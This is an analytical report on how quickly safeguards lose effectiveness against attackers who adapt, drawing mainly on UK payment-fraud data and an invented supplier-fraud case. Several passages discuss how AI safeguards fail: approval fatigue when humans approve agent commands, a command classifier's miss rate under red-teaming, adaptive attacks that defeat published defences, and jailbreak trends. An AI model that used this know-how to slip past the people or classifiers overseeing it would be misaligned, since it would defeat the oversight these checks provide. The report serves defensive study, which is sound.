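# Adaptive attackers and how long procedural AI safeguards last

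## Procedural safeguards and the attackers who adapt to them

A procedural safeguard is a protection that works only if people or organisations keep carrying out a set step. Firms use them to stop payment fraud, for instance by calling a supplier before paying into a new account. AI developers and their customers use them too, for instance by having a person approve each command before an AI agent (a program that does computer tasks by itself) runs it. These safeguards cost little, and a firm can start one the same day, but attackers can find out how they work.

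### An invented case: the contractor's new bank account

Suppose a company pays a cleaning contractor about £48,000 a month. On 2 March the finance director introduces a callback rule, which requires the accounts clerk to confirm any request to change a supplier's bank details by calling the number already on file. Ten days later, fraudsters email the clerk new bank details in the contractor's name. The clerk calls the contractor, whose bookkeeper knows nothing about the request, so the company doesn't pay the fraudsters. A second attempt in April fails in the same way, but this time the clerk replies that the company could not confirm the change by phone, so the fraudsters now know the rule.

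In June the fraudsters write again from the contractor's real mailbox, which they have broken into, saying only that the contractor has moved office and has a new phone number. The callback rule covers bank details but not phone numbers, so the clerk updates the file. In August, while the finance director is on holiday, a request to change the bank details comes in. The clerk calls the number on file, as the rule requires, and one of them confirms the new account. The August and September payments, £96,000 in all, go to the fraudsters. The company finds out in October, when the real contractor asks why nobody has paid.

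The clerk always followed the rule, and an auditor would find a callback in the log for every change of bank details, in August as in March. But the rule's effectiveness, the share of harm it prevented compared with having no safeguard, fell to zero against these fraudsters in under six months. Its shelf life, the time until effectiveness falls to half its starting level, was even shorter.

Most of this is plausible. The NHS Counter Fraud Authority's *Payment diversion fraud* (2026) tells finance staff in the UK's health service to use contact details already on file, and to check that nobody has changed them recently, because fraudsters may ask for that change first. The Walton Centre, an NHS trust, gave a similar warning in July 2022. J.P. Morgan warns its clients that fraudsters who have taken over a supplier's email may also phone the customer themselves, because they know that a callback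 is part of the controls.

The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) describes scams that take over email accounts to divert money transfers, and recommends verifying account changes through a second channel, as a callback does. The FBI put losses from business email compromise at $3 billion in 2025, second only to investment fraud. It attributed just over $30 million of that, about 1%, to AI-written emails and cloned voices, as iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reported. The FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low because victims often cannot tell when AI was used, but impersonation was clearly profitable before voice cloning made it easier.

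### Procedural and technical safeguards

A technical safeguard is one that a machine enforces whether or not anyone remembers it or pays attention. If the company's payment software refused to send more than £5,000 in total to any account added in the past ninety days, the limit would hold even when the clerk was tired or new to the job.

The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) draws a similar line for workplaces. Its *Hierarchy of Controls* ranks engineering controls, such as ventilation and barriers, above administrative ones, such as training and job rotation. Engineering controls work without much human involvement, while administrative controls need continuing effort from workers and their supervisors. The ranking does not apply unchanged to crime, because thieves, unlike solvent fumes, look for ways around a control. In *Future Imperfect*, an article from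 the winter of 2001–02, the Home Office researcher Paul Ekblom gave the example of public buildings that relied on oddly shaped bolts to stop people unscrewing the fittings. Nobody neglected a procedure, but the strategy failed once mail-order catalogues began advertising a universal socket spanner that could grip the bolts.

Most common AI safeguards are partly procedural and partly technical. Callback rules and family code words are almost entirely procedural. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) advises families to agree on a secret word, so that anyone who gets a distressed call in a relative's voice can ask for it. A frightened parent has to remember to ask, because the phone will not prompt them.

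When an AI agent's action needs human approval, the software does stop and wait, but what happens next depends on whether the person reads the command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands were probably harmless. But when Anthropic had a research firm show 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each, only 13.6% refused it. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would, and Anthropic was making the case for replacing the prompts. Even so, 13.6% is very low for a step whose only purpose is to catch such commands.

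Identity checks on the users of a powerful model also combine automated and human work. Software may compare a user's face with an identity document, but staff decide which documents to accept, settle unclear cases and keep up with forgeries. The FBI's 2024 notice lists fake driver's licences among the things criminals make with generative AI.

Classifiers, which look the most technical of these safeguards, still depend on people, though less visibly. A classifier is a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. In Anthropic's test, a classifier that checked the agent's commands blocked 89% of the dangerous ones, and its block rate stayed flat however long the session ran. In a two-week pilot, the safety company Apollo Research attacked the same classifier and passed on the attacks that worked. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by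 giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, measured across those attacks and a separate set that Apollo had kept back. Without that work, the classifier would have kept missing 12%, and attackers would have had more time to find out which attacks it missed.

### Why the attacker usually moves second

An adaptive attacker learns what the defence is and changes method in response, while a fixed attacker uses the same method whatever the defence. A callback rule could hold off a fixed attacker indefinitely, and for the rule's first two months the company in the invented case could not tell which kind it was facing. Tests of AI defences can mislead in the same way. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although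 the original tests of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

The defender usually has to commit first because a procedure must exist before it can stop anything. The company has to write the callback rule down, teach it to staff and apply it to honest suppliers, and each step gives outsiders a chance to learn it. Game-theoretic models of security include this order of play. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) describes the standard version, a Stackelberg game, in which a "leader" (the defender) commits to a strategy and a "follower" (the attacker) then chooses its own, knowing the leader's.

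Going first can also help the defender. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) explains that a defender who commits can sometimes push the attacker towards a less damaging choice, provided the attacker watches before acting. Defenders usually do this with random checks. Suppose a company has time each day to check only one of two kinds of payment request, one that could lose it £30,000 and one that could lose it £10,000, and that a check always catches a fraud. If it always checks the larger kind, an attacker who notices will take £10,000 every time. If it instead chooses at random each day, with a three in four chance of checking the larger kind, the attacker can expect only £7,500 from either kind (a quarter of £30,000 or three quarters of £10,000). Knowing the odds does not help the attacker, who still cannot tell which kind the company will check that day. Security agencies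 have used software based on such games to schedule dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport and Coast Guard patrols in Boston harbour.

The callback rule, by contrast, was predictable. It covered every change of bank details but not changes of phone number, and fraudsters needed to learn that only once. Ekblom called knowledge of what works in crime prevention "a wasting asset" because offenders keep adapting to whatever is in place. The Police Foundation's *Crime prevention must become a central, systematised feature of public policy* (2026) argues that new technology, social change and globalisation are now speeding up the race between offenders and those trying to stop them, and that police forces are falling further behind.

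### Five ways past a procedure

A bypass is any way of reaching the attacker's goal despite the safeguard, including ways that never touch it. Procedures are open to five:

- Use a route the procedure does not cover, as the fraudsters did when they changed the phone number.
- Get a person to hand over the proof, such as the two-factor login codes that the FBI warned in May 2025 attackers were talking people into disclosing.
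- Imitate the signal the procedure relies on, which may be a voice, an identity document or an email address with one letter changed.
- Wait for attention to lapse, or choose a time when it probably has, such as the year-end and summer holiday periods that the NHS Counter Fraud Authority mentions.
- Keep trying until something passes, which costs little if nothing happens to those who fail.

Attackers combine these. The invented fraudsters failed twice, found an uncovered route, waited for August and then had someone imitate the contractor on the phone. Identifying which step did the damage is still useful, because the remedies differ and one can undermine another. Training the clerk to be more careful would have achieved little, since the clerk made the call as instructed. Extending the rule to changes of phone number would have stopped the fraud in June. But requiring people to approve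 more of an AI agent's commands could easily make things worse. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had seen fifty or more prompts, so every extra prompt leaves less attention for the important one.

Sometimes employees skip the step. In one of J.P. Morgan's examples, a company dismisses its bank's alert about a payment because it assumes that staff followed the callback procedure, when a junior employee had skipped it.

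### When attackers go elsewhere

An attacker who meets a good safeguard may switch to an unguarded target or method, which is called displacement. If the fraudsters had given up on the company in April and defrauded another firm instead, the company would have considered its callback rule a complete success, even though the total harm would have been the same.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* lists five forms of displacement, in which offenders change the time, place, target, tactic or type of crime. It calls displacement benign when the new crime does less harm than the old, and malign when it does more. Charles Mann's *Homeland Insecurity* (2002), a profile of the security expert Bruce Schneier, describes a likely case of malign displacement. Car makers in the 1990s made ignitions very hard to hot-wire, which reduced car thefts from car parks but apparently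 contributed to the rise of carjacking.

Displacement does not always happen, and when it does, it need not cancel out the gain. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* summarises a review by Guerette and Bowers of 102 evaluations of crime prevention projects. They found displacement in 26% of the 572 instances where evaluators had looked for it, and the opposite, a fall in crime beyond what the project had targeted, in 27%. In a subsample of 13 studies, the crime that moved to another place was usually less than the crime prevented. The guide also reports that new identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden, with no sign that it turned into other crimes.

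These averages probably overstate how well safeguards work against payment fraud. According to the same guide, career criminals and people who offend for money are more likely to move on to something else, and evaluators may miss a shift into crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud. In research on street crime, distance and unfamiliar ground are much of what keeps offenders from moving, but a fraudster working by email doesn't have to travel to reach the next victim.

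### Failing all at once and failing slowly

Graceful degradation means that once attackers know a bypass, a safeguard loses effectiveness slowly or each successful attack does limited harm. In Mann's account, Schneier holds that the most important thing about a security measure is how well it fails. He borrows the engineering terms "brittle" for systems that collapse when one part fails and "ductile" for those that give way gradually. Strong encryption can be brittle. When FBI agents could not read an encrypted file on Nicodemo Scarfo's computer, they recorded his keystrokes and got the passphrase, after which the encryption protected nothing. A reinforced cockpit door is more ductile. Knowing about it does not help hijackers, and it is in their way however they got on board.

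Once the fraudsters controlled the phone number, the callback rule stopped none of the money, and they could have collected every month until the contractor complained. Report Fraud's *Mandate fraud*, advice from the UK police, suggests sending a small test payment before a large one and confirming that the intended recipient has received it. This limits the loss only if the confirmation comes from the real supplier. In the invented case, the clerk would have called the number on file, and the fraudsters would have confirmed that the money had arrived.

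The £5,000 limit on new accounts would have worked better because it does not depend on who answers the phone. Even if the fraudsters had known about the limit and answered every call, they would have got £5,000 instead of £96,000, because the real contractor complained before the ninety days were up. However, an honest contractor who changes banks in August may wait until November for most of its money. The company will want a way to release payments early in such cases, perhaps by sending someone to the contractor's office, but fraudsters could study that procedure too.

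## How to measure how long a safeguard lasts

The fraudsters in the invented case first got past the callback rule in August, five months after it began. Other companies cannot use that date to predict how long their own rules will last, because they may face attackers who have never thought of changing the phone number first. Claims about how long safeguards last often confuse three different times.

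One measure of how long a safeguard lasts is the time until any attacker first gets past it, which shows only that a bypass exists. Another is the time until the bypass is common among attackers, which is usually longer and depends on how fast they copy, sell or rediscover it. A third is the time until losses return to their old level, which depends on more than how far the bypass has spread. Losses can return because attacks have multiplied, even if the safeguard still stops the same share of them, and they may never return if the attackers who know the bypass can earn more elsewhere.

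### Effectiveness and shelf life

A safeguard's effectiveness at time t after it starts is

E(t) = 1 − L_with(t) / L_without(t)

where L_with is the loss over some period, such as a month, with the safeguard in place, and L_without is the loss there would have been in the same period without it. The shelf life is the time at which E has halved.

Suppose 400 similar companies draw lots to decide which half will adopt a callback rule in March. That month, the companies with the rule lose a total of £20,000 and the others lose £100,000, so the rule is 80% effective. In December, the losses are £90,000 and £150,000, so effectiveness has halved to 40% and the rule's shelf life is nine months. The starting level also matters, because a rule that falls from 80% to 40% is still more effective after nine months than one that stays at 20%.

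Nobody can observe L_without for the companies that have the rule, because a company cannot spend the same month both with and without it. It is estimated from the other 200 companies instead. Drawing lots to decide which companies get the rule matters because companies that choose to adopt a rule may be more careful than the rest, or may have just lost money to fraud.

Even with a fair draw, comparing the groups can mislead if attackers move from one to the other. Suppose £20,000 of the unprotected companies' March losses came from fraudsters the rule had driven away from the protected ones. Without the rule, each group would have lost £80,000, so the rule's effectiveness for the companies using it was 75%, not 80%. It saved them £60,000 but increased the other companies' losses by £20,000.

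If a bank wants to protect all its customers eventually, it can instead introduce a new check in one region after another, in random order, and use the regions still waiting as the comparison. The bank subtracts any fall in losses in the waiting regions from the fall over the same months in regions where the check has started. This removes the effects of lasting differences between regions and of nationwide trends.

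Staggering the rollout also helps to show whether attackers' knowledge spreads. If the check works well at first in the early regions but poorly from its first day in the late ones, attackers have probably brought the bypass with them. Once the last region has the check, however, the bank has no unchecked region left for comparison, and this is when it would most like to know how well the check still works. To keep measuring, the bank has to leave some payments unchecked, and some customers may lose money as a result.

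### When an attacker stays, moves or quits

Whether a safeguard lasts also depends on what else the attacker could be doing. An attack is worth making if

pV − c > 0

where p is its chance of success, V is what a success is worth to the attacker, and c is the cost of trying. The attacker switches when another route pays more.

In another invented example, a fraudster who sends fake changes of bank details has a 10% chance of getting £40,000, and each attempt costs £1,000 in time and materials. The expected profit is £3,000 an attempt. A callback rule then halves the chance of success to 5%, which cuts the profit to £1,000. What the fraudster does next depends on the best alternative use of the same effort:

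| Best alternative | Fraudster's choice | Company's expected loss per attempt | Expected loss to all victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different fraud with a profit of £600 | Stays | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| A different fraud with a profit of £1,500 (a 5% chance of £50,000, at a cost of £1,000) | Moves | £0 | £2,500 |
| Honest work paying £1,200 | Quits | £0 | £0 |

Before the rule, the expected loss was £4,000. The company does better when the fraudster moves than when the fraudster stays, but victims as a whole lose more to the new fraud.

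The calculation also shows that a safeguard can become less effective without anyone finding a new bypass. If each attempt had cost £2,500, the rule would have turned a profit of £1,500 into a loss of £500, leaving the fraudster no reason to continue. If better tools later cut the cost to £500, the same attempt would make a profit of £1,500 despite the rule. AI is already cutting costs of this kind in software attacks. According to Google Cloud, attackers have begun using language models to help write exploits, which are code that takes advantage of software flaws.

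Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) argued in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* that attackers who go after many computers will keep using an old exploit until it stops being profitable, because developing a new one is expensive. They tested this on two million attack signatures recorded by the security firm Symantec. Among computers attacked more than once, it took about 800 days before a new attack was more likely to target a different flaw than the same one. Allodi and colleagues could not see when attackers adopted a new exploit, so they used the gap between attacks on similar computers as a proxy. Their data also date from 2013 or earlier, when writing an exploit took more skilled labour than it does now.

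If fraudsters behave the same way, a workaround for callback rules could stay rare for years while most companies have no such rule, because the old method still works on them. The workaround would spread once most companies had adopted the rule. A pilot at a few companies would therefore make the rule seem to last longer than it would if every company used it.

### Counting the safeguards that have not failed

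Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before an event such as a death or a breakdown. Its central quantity, the hazard rate, is the chance of the event per unit of time for something that has survived so far. With a constant hazard h, the share surviving to time t is e^(−ht). *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) gives the standard formula for converting a probability P over a period t into a hazard, h = −ln(1 − P)/t. A 20% chance of failure within a year thus means a hazard of about 0.22 a year and a 36% chance of failure within two years, not 40%.

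Researchers who study AI models sometimes count attempts instead of days. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) defines the hazard for an AI agent as the chance that the next attack strategy breaks its safeguards, given that all the earlier ones failed. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) counts how many answers a model must generate to the same prompt before one is unsafe.

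Any study of how long safeguards last ends with some still unbroken. Leaving these out makes safeguards look shorter-lived than they are, because only the failures remain, while counting them as permanent makes safeguards look longer-lived. Survival analysis treats them as censored, meaning that each lasted at least as long as it was observed. The method assumes that censored safeguards would have failed at about the same rate as others of the same age. That assumption is wrong if, for example, companies tend to drop a rule just before they expect it to fail.

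Ablon and Bogart's RAND Corporation study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), shows how much difference censoring can make. They obtained a private research group's records of 207 exploits for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws with no public fix. The records covered 2002 to 2016. An exploit was "born" when the group, which they call BUSBY, found the flaw and "died" when someone else made the flaw public. The study therefore measured the life of the attacker's tool rather than of a safeguard, or in this report's terms, how long a bypass can exist before the public learns of it.

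Ablon and Bogart had the dates and status they needed for 127 of the exploits. By the end of the study, 63 had died and 64 were still alive. Of the 63, 36 died within two years, so counting only the dead exploits would put the median life at under two years. Counting the living ones as well, the median was 5.07 years.

The calculation goes year by year. In the first year, 26 of the 127 exploits died and 5 were censored, meaning the study ended before they were a year old. If each censored exploit counts as half an exploit at risk, the chance of surviving the year was 1 − 26/124.5, or 79.1%. In the second year, 10 of the remaining 96 died and 7 were censored, which gives 1 − 10/92.5, or 89.2%. Multiplying the two gives a 71% chance of surviving both years. To estimate the average life, Ablon and Bogart had to extend the curve beyond their data, so they assumed a constant hazard of 0.145 a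 year, which gives an average of 1/0.145, or 6.9 years.

A constant hazard would mean that an exploit that had stayed secret for five years was no safer than a new one. The deaths in the first year suggest a higher risk early on, but the sample was too small to be sure. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* found a clear decline for a different event, the first attack on a flaw after its disclosure. With one of its recommended settings, the hazard on day 90 is about a tenth of what it was on day 1. Similarly, a year without a bypass is a reason to trust a callback rule more only if the rule's hazard falls with age.

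The RAND figures come from a single source, and some exploits listed as alive may have been dead, because other people could have found the same flaws without disclosing them. Estimates of how often people find the same flaw vary with the sample. Ablon and Bogart calculated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stockpile in a typical year, but their stockpile included flaws in software that nobody maintained any more. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), which used more than 2,600 flaws, put the rediscovery rate at 12.7% overall and 21.9% for Android in 2016 and 2017.

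### How AI has changed the discovery of flaws

AI tools have since made it much more likely that several people will find the same flaw at once. Willy Tarreau, who helps maintain the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), wrote in a comment reposted by Willison (2026) that the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day by early 2026, most of them correct. Duplicate reports, which he said had never happened before, were arriving daily. According to new kernel documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers tend to find such bugs simultaneously, often on the same day.

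An attacker may sometimes need only a hint about a flaw to exploit it. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer who knew roughly what an undisclosed flaw was about and found that AI agents could work out the exploit from that, well before the public patch. The median of five years comes from records that end in 2016, so it is a poor guide to how long flaws that current AI tools can find will stay secret.

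Attackers are also exploiting flaws sooner after disclosure, though AI may not be the cause. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) uses a public dataset of 3,549 flaws paired with exploits. The share exploited on or before the day of disclosure has roughly tripled since 2018, and so has the share exploited within 24 hours. The median flaw in the 2025 data was exploited by the time it was disclosed. But the dataset leaves out flaws that nobody has exploited, so it cannot show how long a typical flaw goes without an attack. Finding flaws has become much faster, but Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported that attackers had used only about 1% of the flaws found with AI.

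### What distorts the figures

Anyone who collects cases from press reports will think that safeguards fail sooner than they do, because the press covers safeguards that were defeated and not those that survived. When a callback stops a fraud, for example, the only record may be a line in the clerk's log. Relying on press reports is like estimating how long exploits last from RAND's 63 dead exploits without the 64 living ones.

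Publicity may have had this effect on views of jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting an AI model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) examined more than two million real conversations, some from communities devoted to jailbreaking. Users' attacks had not become more complex over time, and the models' answers had become less toxic. Toxicity is a crude measure, since a polite answer can still help someone commit a crime, but the trend is not what we would expect if defences were steadily failing.

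Reported losses lag behind real ones, which makes a failing safeguard look better than it is. In the invented case, the company did not notice the fraud until October, so reviewers at the end of September would have found no losses and rated the rule 100% effective. Analysts can reduce the error by dating each loss to the day the money left and waiting several months before judging a recent period.

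When attacks increase, a before-and-after comparison understates how well a safeguard works. The 200 companies with the callback rule lost £90,000 in December, 10% less than the roughly £100,000 they lost each month before the rule, but the comparison group shows that the rule prevented 40% of losses. More attacks can also make the first bypass happen sooner. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of finding a bypass, attackers who make 100 attempts a month will need ten months on average, and attackers who make 1,000 will need one month. The safeguard is equally strong in both cases, so a study that reports the time to the first bypass should also report how many attempts attackers made.

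Displaced losses often appear under another heading. The UK's payment fraud figures, for example, count card fraud separately from payments that victims were tricked into making themselves, so one can fall while the other rises. Total fraud losses would include both, but they change for so many reasons that the effect of one rule may be too small to see. A more practical approach is to identify, before a rule starts, which other kinds of fraud the fraudsters it targets could most easily switch to, and to track losses from those as well.

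## Moving to payments the rule does not cover

UK payment fraud is a good test of whether fraudsters move when a safeguard blocks them. British banks have reported their losses by type of fraud for years, and the starting dates of the main safeguards are public.

### Chip cards and online purchases

The data on a magnetic stripe does not change between payments, so anyone who copies the stripe can make a working duplicate of the card. A chip uses a secret key, which never leaves the card, to calculate a new code for each payment. In its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, attributes the fall in counterfeit card fraud since 2008 to chips. Losses fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025. Fraudsters still copy stripes at cash machines, but they typically use the duplicates in countries that have not yet switched to chips. As more countries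 switched, the duplicates became less useful, so this technical safeguard became more effective over time.

The chip does nothing when a fraudster types stolen card details into a website. Banks call this remote purchase fraud, and in 2025 it cost £423.5 million, or 71% of all losses on UK cards. Some of it now depends on tricking cardholders into sharing the one-time passcodes that approve online purchases.

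The figures since 2016 do not show fraud moving from counterfeit cards to remote purchases, although this looks like a textbook case of displacement. Remote purchases already made up 70% of card losses in 2016, at £432.3 million, and those losses have fallen slightly since then, while counterfeit losses fell by £32 million. If counterfeiters switched to online purchases, most of them did it earlier. Online shopping was also growing, which would have attracted fraudsters even without the chip. The big change since 2016 is that the average loss per remote purchase fraud has fallen from £300 to £132, while the number of cases has more than doubled, to 3.2 million.

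### What a name check can detect

Chips and passwords keep out people who are not the account holder. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the fraudster tricks the account holder into sending the money, so the bank sees the right customer using the right password. The UK's main check against this is Confirmation of Payee. A customer setting up a new payment enters the payee's name, sort code and account number. The customer's bank sends these to the payee's bank, which compares the name with its records and replies that the name matches, nearly matches or does not match. The customer sees the reply and decides whether to go ahead.

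The bank's comparison of the name with the account number is a technical safeguard, but deciding how to respond to the result is procedural. In the invented case of the cleaning contractor, the clerk would have entered the contractor's name with the fraudsters' account number, and the bank would probably have reported a mismatch. That would have given the clerk a second chance to stop the fraud after the callback failed. But the clerk might well have called the number on file to ask about the mismatch and reached the fraudsters again.

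The check can help only when the victim has a real payee in mind and the money is about to go to someone else. If a victim believes that a fraudster's investment company is genuine, the name on the account may match the one the victim enters.

Payment warnings have a similar limit. When a bank's software flags a payment as risky, the customer sees a message before the money leaves. If a caller claiming to be from the bank tells the customer to move savings to a "safe account", the bank can contradict that story directly by warning that banks never ask for this. UK Finance thinks such messages, together with advertising campaigns, probably explain much of the fall in bank and police impersonation scams. The bank has less to contradict in an investment scam, because the customer knows who the payee is and has often spent weeks getting to know them. The first payments also tend to be small,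 so later, larger ones look less unusual.

It is uncertain how well the name check worked. The UK's six largest banking groups introduced it in 2020. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) compared fraud at firms with and without the check, counting only the types of scam the check might stop. By the third quarter of 2021 the check appeared to have cut losses by 10%, and a quarter later by 17%. By the second quarter of 2022 the regulator found no discernible effect, which, taken at face value, means the check worked for less than two years.

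The 10% and 17% figures may be too high, because fraud moving from protected firms to unprotected ones makes a safeguard look better in this comparison than it is. The effect may have disappeared later because fraudsters had learned to talk customers past a mismatch, as several payment firms told the regulator, or because the firms without the check had improved in other ways. The regulator still used the range of 10% to 17% to estimate what extending the check would achieve, and left out the most recent quarter. It argued that the true benefit would probably be larger, because fraudsters would have fewer unprotected firms to move to.

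The value of accidental payments to the wrong account fell by 35% in the first full year of checks at the six groups. Unlike attackers, people who mistype an account number are not trying to get past the check.

The regulator also saw some evidence that fraudsters were moving to firms without the check. These firms handled less than 5% of the value sent over Faster Payments, the UK's system for near-instant bank transfers, but received 15% to 20% of the relevant scam losses. They may have had weaker controls all along, but the fraud they received was also rising. The regulator ordered about 400 more firms to adopt the check, one group by October 2023 and the rest by October 2024. The check now covers 99% of Faster Payments, according to *Protection and fraud prevention in payments*.

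### Losses by type of scam

UK Finance sorts APP fraud into eight types. In four of them, which it calls malicious redirection, the victim means to pay someone real and the fraudster diverts the money. In the other four, which it calls malicious payee fraud, the victim pays the intended person, who turns out to be the fraudster.

| Type of scam | Losses in 2020 | Losses in 2024 | Losses in 2025 |
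|---|---|---|---|
| **Redirection** | | | |
| Invoice (false bank details for a real supplier or solicitor) | £68.8m | £43.1m | £41.3m |
| CEO (a false order from the boss) | £4.8m | £11.9m | £5.6m |
| Impersonation of a bank or the police | £90.9m | £67.9m | £55.5m |
| Other impersonation (a utility or tax office, for example) | £55.8m | £37.2m | £36.9m |
| **Malicious payee** | | | |
| Investment (a fake fund or asset) | £109.4m | £158.1m | £221.5m |
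| Purchase (goods that never arrive) | £51.1m | £98.7m | £118.1m |
| Advance fee (a fee or deposit for something that does not exist) | £22.2m | £35.3m | £58.4m |
| Romance (a fake relationship) | £17.8m | £31.8m | £39.2m |
| **All APP fraud** | **£420.7m** | **£484.0m** | **£576.4m** |

Redirection scams fell from 52% of losses in 2020 to 24% in 2025. Three of the four redirection types were at their lowest since comparable records began in 2020, and the fourth, CEO fraud, had been lower only in 2020. All four types of malicious payee fraud reached record highs, and total losses rose by 19% in a year. The regulator had said a name check could help with the four types that fell. This pattern is consistent with the check and the warnings pushing fraudsters into the other four types, but does not prove that they did.

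### Whether the same fraudsters moved

If that were the whole explanation, losses to malicious payees should have risen most when redirection losses were falling fastest. Adding up UK Finance's figures for each group shows a different pattern:

| Year | Redirection | Malicious payee |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £220m | £200m |
| 2021 | £284m | £299m |
| 2022 | £241m | £245m |
| 2023 | £198m | £262m |
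| 2024 | £160m | £324m |
| 2025 | £139m | £437m |

Losses in both groups rose in 2021 and fell in 2022. In 2025 redirection losses fell by only £21 million, the smallest fall in the series, while losses to malicious payees rose by £113 million. The comparison also depends on the starting year. Between 2021 and 2025 redirection losses fell by about £145 million and losses to malicious payees rose by about £138 million, which looks as if losses simply moved from one group to the other. Starting from 2020, the rise is nearly three times the fall. Some fraudsters may well have switched, but the figures count losses, not offenders, so they cannot show how many did.

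Late reporting distorts the dates. UK Finance records a loss when a bank closes the case, and victims of investment scams can keep believing in the investment for a long time. The average delay may be as long as 18 months, based on 594 cases from Refundee, a company that helps victims claim refunds. Its clients may not be typical. Many of the investment losses in the 2025 figures probably came from scams that began in 2023 or 2024. If so, investment fraud grew earlier than the table suggests. Late reporting cannot explain much of the rise in purchase scams, because buyers soon notice that their goods have not arrived. Losses from the three types other than investment rose by a combined £50 million in 2025.

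Another explanation is that malicious payee fraud became more attractive in its own right. UK Finance says that fake adverts and social media posts promising high returns are driving investment scams. A fraudster who impersonates a bank usually has to phone victims one at a time, while an advert can reach thousands of people and prompt the interested ones to get in touch. A lower cost per attempt, c in the formula pV − c, would draw in new fraudsters even if nobody had made redirection harder. The consumer group Which? says that UK rules requiring platforms to tackle fraudulent adverts will not take effect until 2027 at the earliest.

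However, the data on where scams start only partly support this explanation. The share of APP losses from scams that began online rose only slightly, from 30% in 2023 to 32% in 2025. The share from scams that began by phone or text fell from 43% to 28%, which fits the decline in impersonation. The share from scams whose origin the banks could not establish rose from 11% to 24%, and if many of those scams began with adverts, the reported online share is much too low.

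### The reimbursement rules of October 2024

Until October 2024, many banks refunded victims of APP fraud under a voluntary code, but a bank that had received the stolen money generally paid nothing. The Payment Systems Regulator then introduced rules for Faster Payments that require the victim's bank to refund eligible victims, usually within five business days and up to £85,000 per claim. The bank that received the money pays half. The rules cover individuals, charities and very small businesses. A bank can refuse a customer who was not careful enough, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist. In the year to March 2026, banks rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026).

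Having to refund victims gives banks a reason to prevent fraud. Banks improved their monitoring of outgoing payments and looked harder for "mule" accounts, which fraudsters use to receive and pass on stolen money. One bank introduced new rules for detecting impersonation and added a feature to its app that shows customers whether a call is really from the bank. It reported that bank impersonation scams had since fallen by more than 70%.

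The regulator commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to assess the rules. The consultancy's *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (July 2026) found that losses over Faster Payments were 21% lower in the first year of the rules than in April to December 2023, after an adjustment for the summer peak. That is equivalent to £73 million a year. Losses also fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million sent, so lower use of Faster Payments does not explain the result.

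Losses fell by 21% on this measure, while UK Finance reported a 19% rise for 2025. The two used different starting points, and UK Finance also counted business and international payments. More importantly, Frontier Economics dated each scam by when the victim paid. To compare periods fairly, it counted only scams that victims reported within six months. This captured about 80% of the reported losses from 2023 but left out many investment scams. UK Finance objected that this gives an incomplete picture, which is true for investment fraud. The evaluators say they cannot yet judge how investment scams have changed since the rules began.

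Slow reporting of investment scams may not explain the whole gap, though. Frontier Economics also checked UK Finance's figures for Faster Payments excluding investment scams. Counted by date of claim, losses in the second half of 2025 were still 21% higher than two years earlier.

It is also hard to say how much of the fall the rules caused, because they applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group. The evaluators instead checked whether the firms with the most to lose had improved the most. The five firms that had received the most fraud, relative to the payments they handled, cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. Among the five that had received the least, the largest cut was 23%, and some made none. This is what we would expect if the prospect of paying refunds had made banks act, and interviews with the banks support that explanation. But unusually high rates often fall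 on their own.

The name check may also explain some of the improvement at the worst firms. Its last two expansions came in October 2023 and October 2024, while the evaluators were measuring. They expected these to matter little because the check already covered about 90% of transactions, but the firms that still lacked it in 2022 were receiving far more than their share of the scams it might stop. The evaluators concluded that the rules were at least partly responsible for the fall. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* attributed the whole £73 million fall to the regulator's policy.

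### Payments outside the rules

The rules do not cover payments to foreign accounts, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, or most transfers between a customer's own accounts. Consumers' losses on international payments were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million that year to an estimated £60 million in 2025. Losses through crypto exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million over the same two years, according to a rough estimate based on 13 firms.

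Fraudsters care whether the payment goes through and whether they can keep the money. They have no direct reason to care whether the victim gets a refund, so the limits of the rules would affect them only through what banks do, for example if banks watched excluded payments less closely. Frontier Economics suggests that UK banks' improvement at finding mule accounts may also have led more fraudsters to ask victims to send money abroad. Most of the evaluators' interviewees thought that at least some fraud had moved.

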